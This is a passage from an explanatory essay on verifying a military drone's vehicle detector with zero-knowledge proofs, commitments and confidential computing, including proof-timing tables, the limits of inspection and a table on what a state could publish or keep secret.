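The other side can check this without repeating the calculation. To compare two secret lists of a million numbers, it can treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial and compare the two polynomials at one random point. If the lists differ, the polynomials agree at fewer than a million of roughly 10⁷⁶ possible points, so a wrong list has almost no chance of passing. Wang (2025) uses this idea in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* to check the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Further cryptography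 lets the owner answer the check without revealing the numbers.

Making these proofs takes far longer than the calculation itself. *zkComposer* (2026) found that a system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response, about 1,560 times as long as the model took to generate it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed another system, zkLLM, on a language model with 7 billion parameters. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) tested many kinds of model, including RetinaNet, an object detector. The systems ran on different machines, so the times are only roughly comparable.

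| System and task | Parameters | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, language model | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| ZKTorch, language model, one token | 7 billion | 44 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| ZKTorch, image classifier, one small picture | 26 million | 1.7 hours | 1 minute |
| ZKTorch, object detector, one 800 × 800 picture | 34 million | 14.7 hours | 20 minutes |

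The proof for the object detector took 20 times as long as the one for ZKTorch's language model, although the detector has about 1/200 as many parameters. A detector applies the same weights repeatedly across a large image, and the proof has to cover every step.

If the time grows in proportion to the number of pictures, a test on 1,000 pictures would take Chen's server about 20 months, or 100 such servers six days. A defence ministry could run such a test once or twice a year, but it couldn't prove everything the drone does, since one second of video at 30 frames per second would take the single server 18 days. These timings date from July 2025, and newer systems may be faster. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, splits the work by layer so that many machines can share it.

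Researchers are also trying much larger models. Wang designed a system for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but timed only some of its components, one of which took more than five hours. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* produces proofs in milliseconds, but it replaces the usual cryptographic guarantee with an assumption about how neural networks behave. Its proofs also include some of the model's weights, so the method is a poor choice for a military detector.

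### What the proof leaves out

Even a perfect proof covers only the committed model, so the border state could prove that one detector is excellent and load another onto its drones. To rule this out, the rival would have to check the drones' software, and the owner would have to keep the rival from learning anything else about the drones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say that nuclear inspectors could distinguish missiles by measuring neutrons, but that no equivalent measurement exists for AI. They want rivals to agree on which components, such as weights, code or logs, to open to inspection under privacy protections. The owner would also need a new commitment and proof each time it retrained the detector.

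The proof also doesn't show that the test was a good one. A detector could score 98% on summer pictures and fail in snow. If the owner knows the test pictures in advance, it can train the detector on them. Letting the rival choose the pictures after the owner commits to a model would prevent this, but the rival might then fill the test with trucks under camouflage nets to learn how well the nets work. It could also run two tests that differ by one picture and compare the scores to learn how the detector handled that picture.

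It would be safer for the two sides to agree on a large, varied pool of pictures and draw the test from it at random after the commitment. The owner would prove only that the detector reached an agreed score. The owner could still train the detector on the whole pool, but if the pool were varied enough, that would improve the detector.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs don't hide a model's architecture. In RAND's small experiment, knowing the architecture alone gained an attacker only 3 points, so disclosing it may be acceptable, provided the declared design doesn't identify the public model the owner started from.

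The same report describes confidential computing as a promising alternative. The detector would run in a sealed part of a chip, and the chip would issue a signed record of which model it had run. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but Wang warns that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from such chips. Rivals would also have to agree on whose chip to trust. Bucknall and colleagues point out that designing special hardware for this could require each side to reveal sensitive details of its existing technology.

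A commitment can be useful without any proof. The border state could write down its detector's known faults, give the rival a fingerprint of the list and keep the list secret. If a drone later struck a bus at dusk, the state could release the list, and the rival could confirm that the dusk fault was on it before the strike. This would make the state's explanation more believable without exposing the faults beforehand, and it would require almost no resources. But the state would have to release the whole list, and a long one would give it an excuse for almost anything. The list also wouldn't prove that the fault had caused the strike.

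### A release plan for the vehicle detector

The border state could combine these methods. The plan below assumes a tense peace, a few allies with similar drones, and an independent auditor at home.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that drones use AI to find vehicles | Publish | The rival almost certainly assumes it |
| Rules against crossing the border or firing first | Publish | They prevent misunderstandings only if the rival knows them |
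| Test conditions and the officials who approve the detector | Publish, with the list as a minimum | They contain no scores, and secret trials can hide the gaps |
| Proof that the detector reached an agreed mark | Share with the rival if it does the same | It reveals a lower limit on performance, but not where the detector fails |
| Results for each condition | Share with the auditor and allies | An opponent could use them at once, without any computing |
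| Name of the public model it started from | Share with allies | They may have the same flaws, but an opponent could build a close surrogate |
| Training pictures and known gaps in them | Share with the auditor; give allies only what a repair needs | The pictures help an attacker build a surrogate, and the gaps suggest where to hide |
| Weights | Keep secret; let the auditor test the model on site | A rival needs them for an attack but not for reassurance |
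| Cameras, their resolution and the fusion rule | Keep secret, except from the auditor | Replacing a sensor across the fleet could take years |
| Notice of an accident | Send to the rival within the hour | A delay could lead to retaliation |
| Cause of an accident | Tell allies at once; publish a summary after the repair | Allies may have the same fault, and the rival could exploit it until then |

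If the border state found the dusk fault before any accident, it would first tell its crews not to rely on the detector at dusk, then warn its allies and start the five-week repair. Testers would try the new version on unfamiliar buses and lorries. The state would wait until that version passed and its allies had repaired their own before publishing a summary that its rival could use to check its own detector.

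The missing infrared camera is a harder problem because retraining can't supply one. The state can forbid its crews to use the detector for targeting after dark and tell its auditor why. But if it published that order as a safety measure, its rival would know to move the trucks at night.
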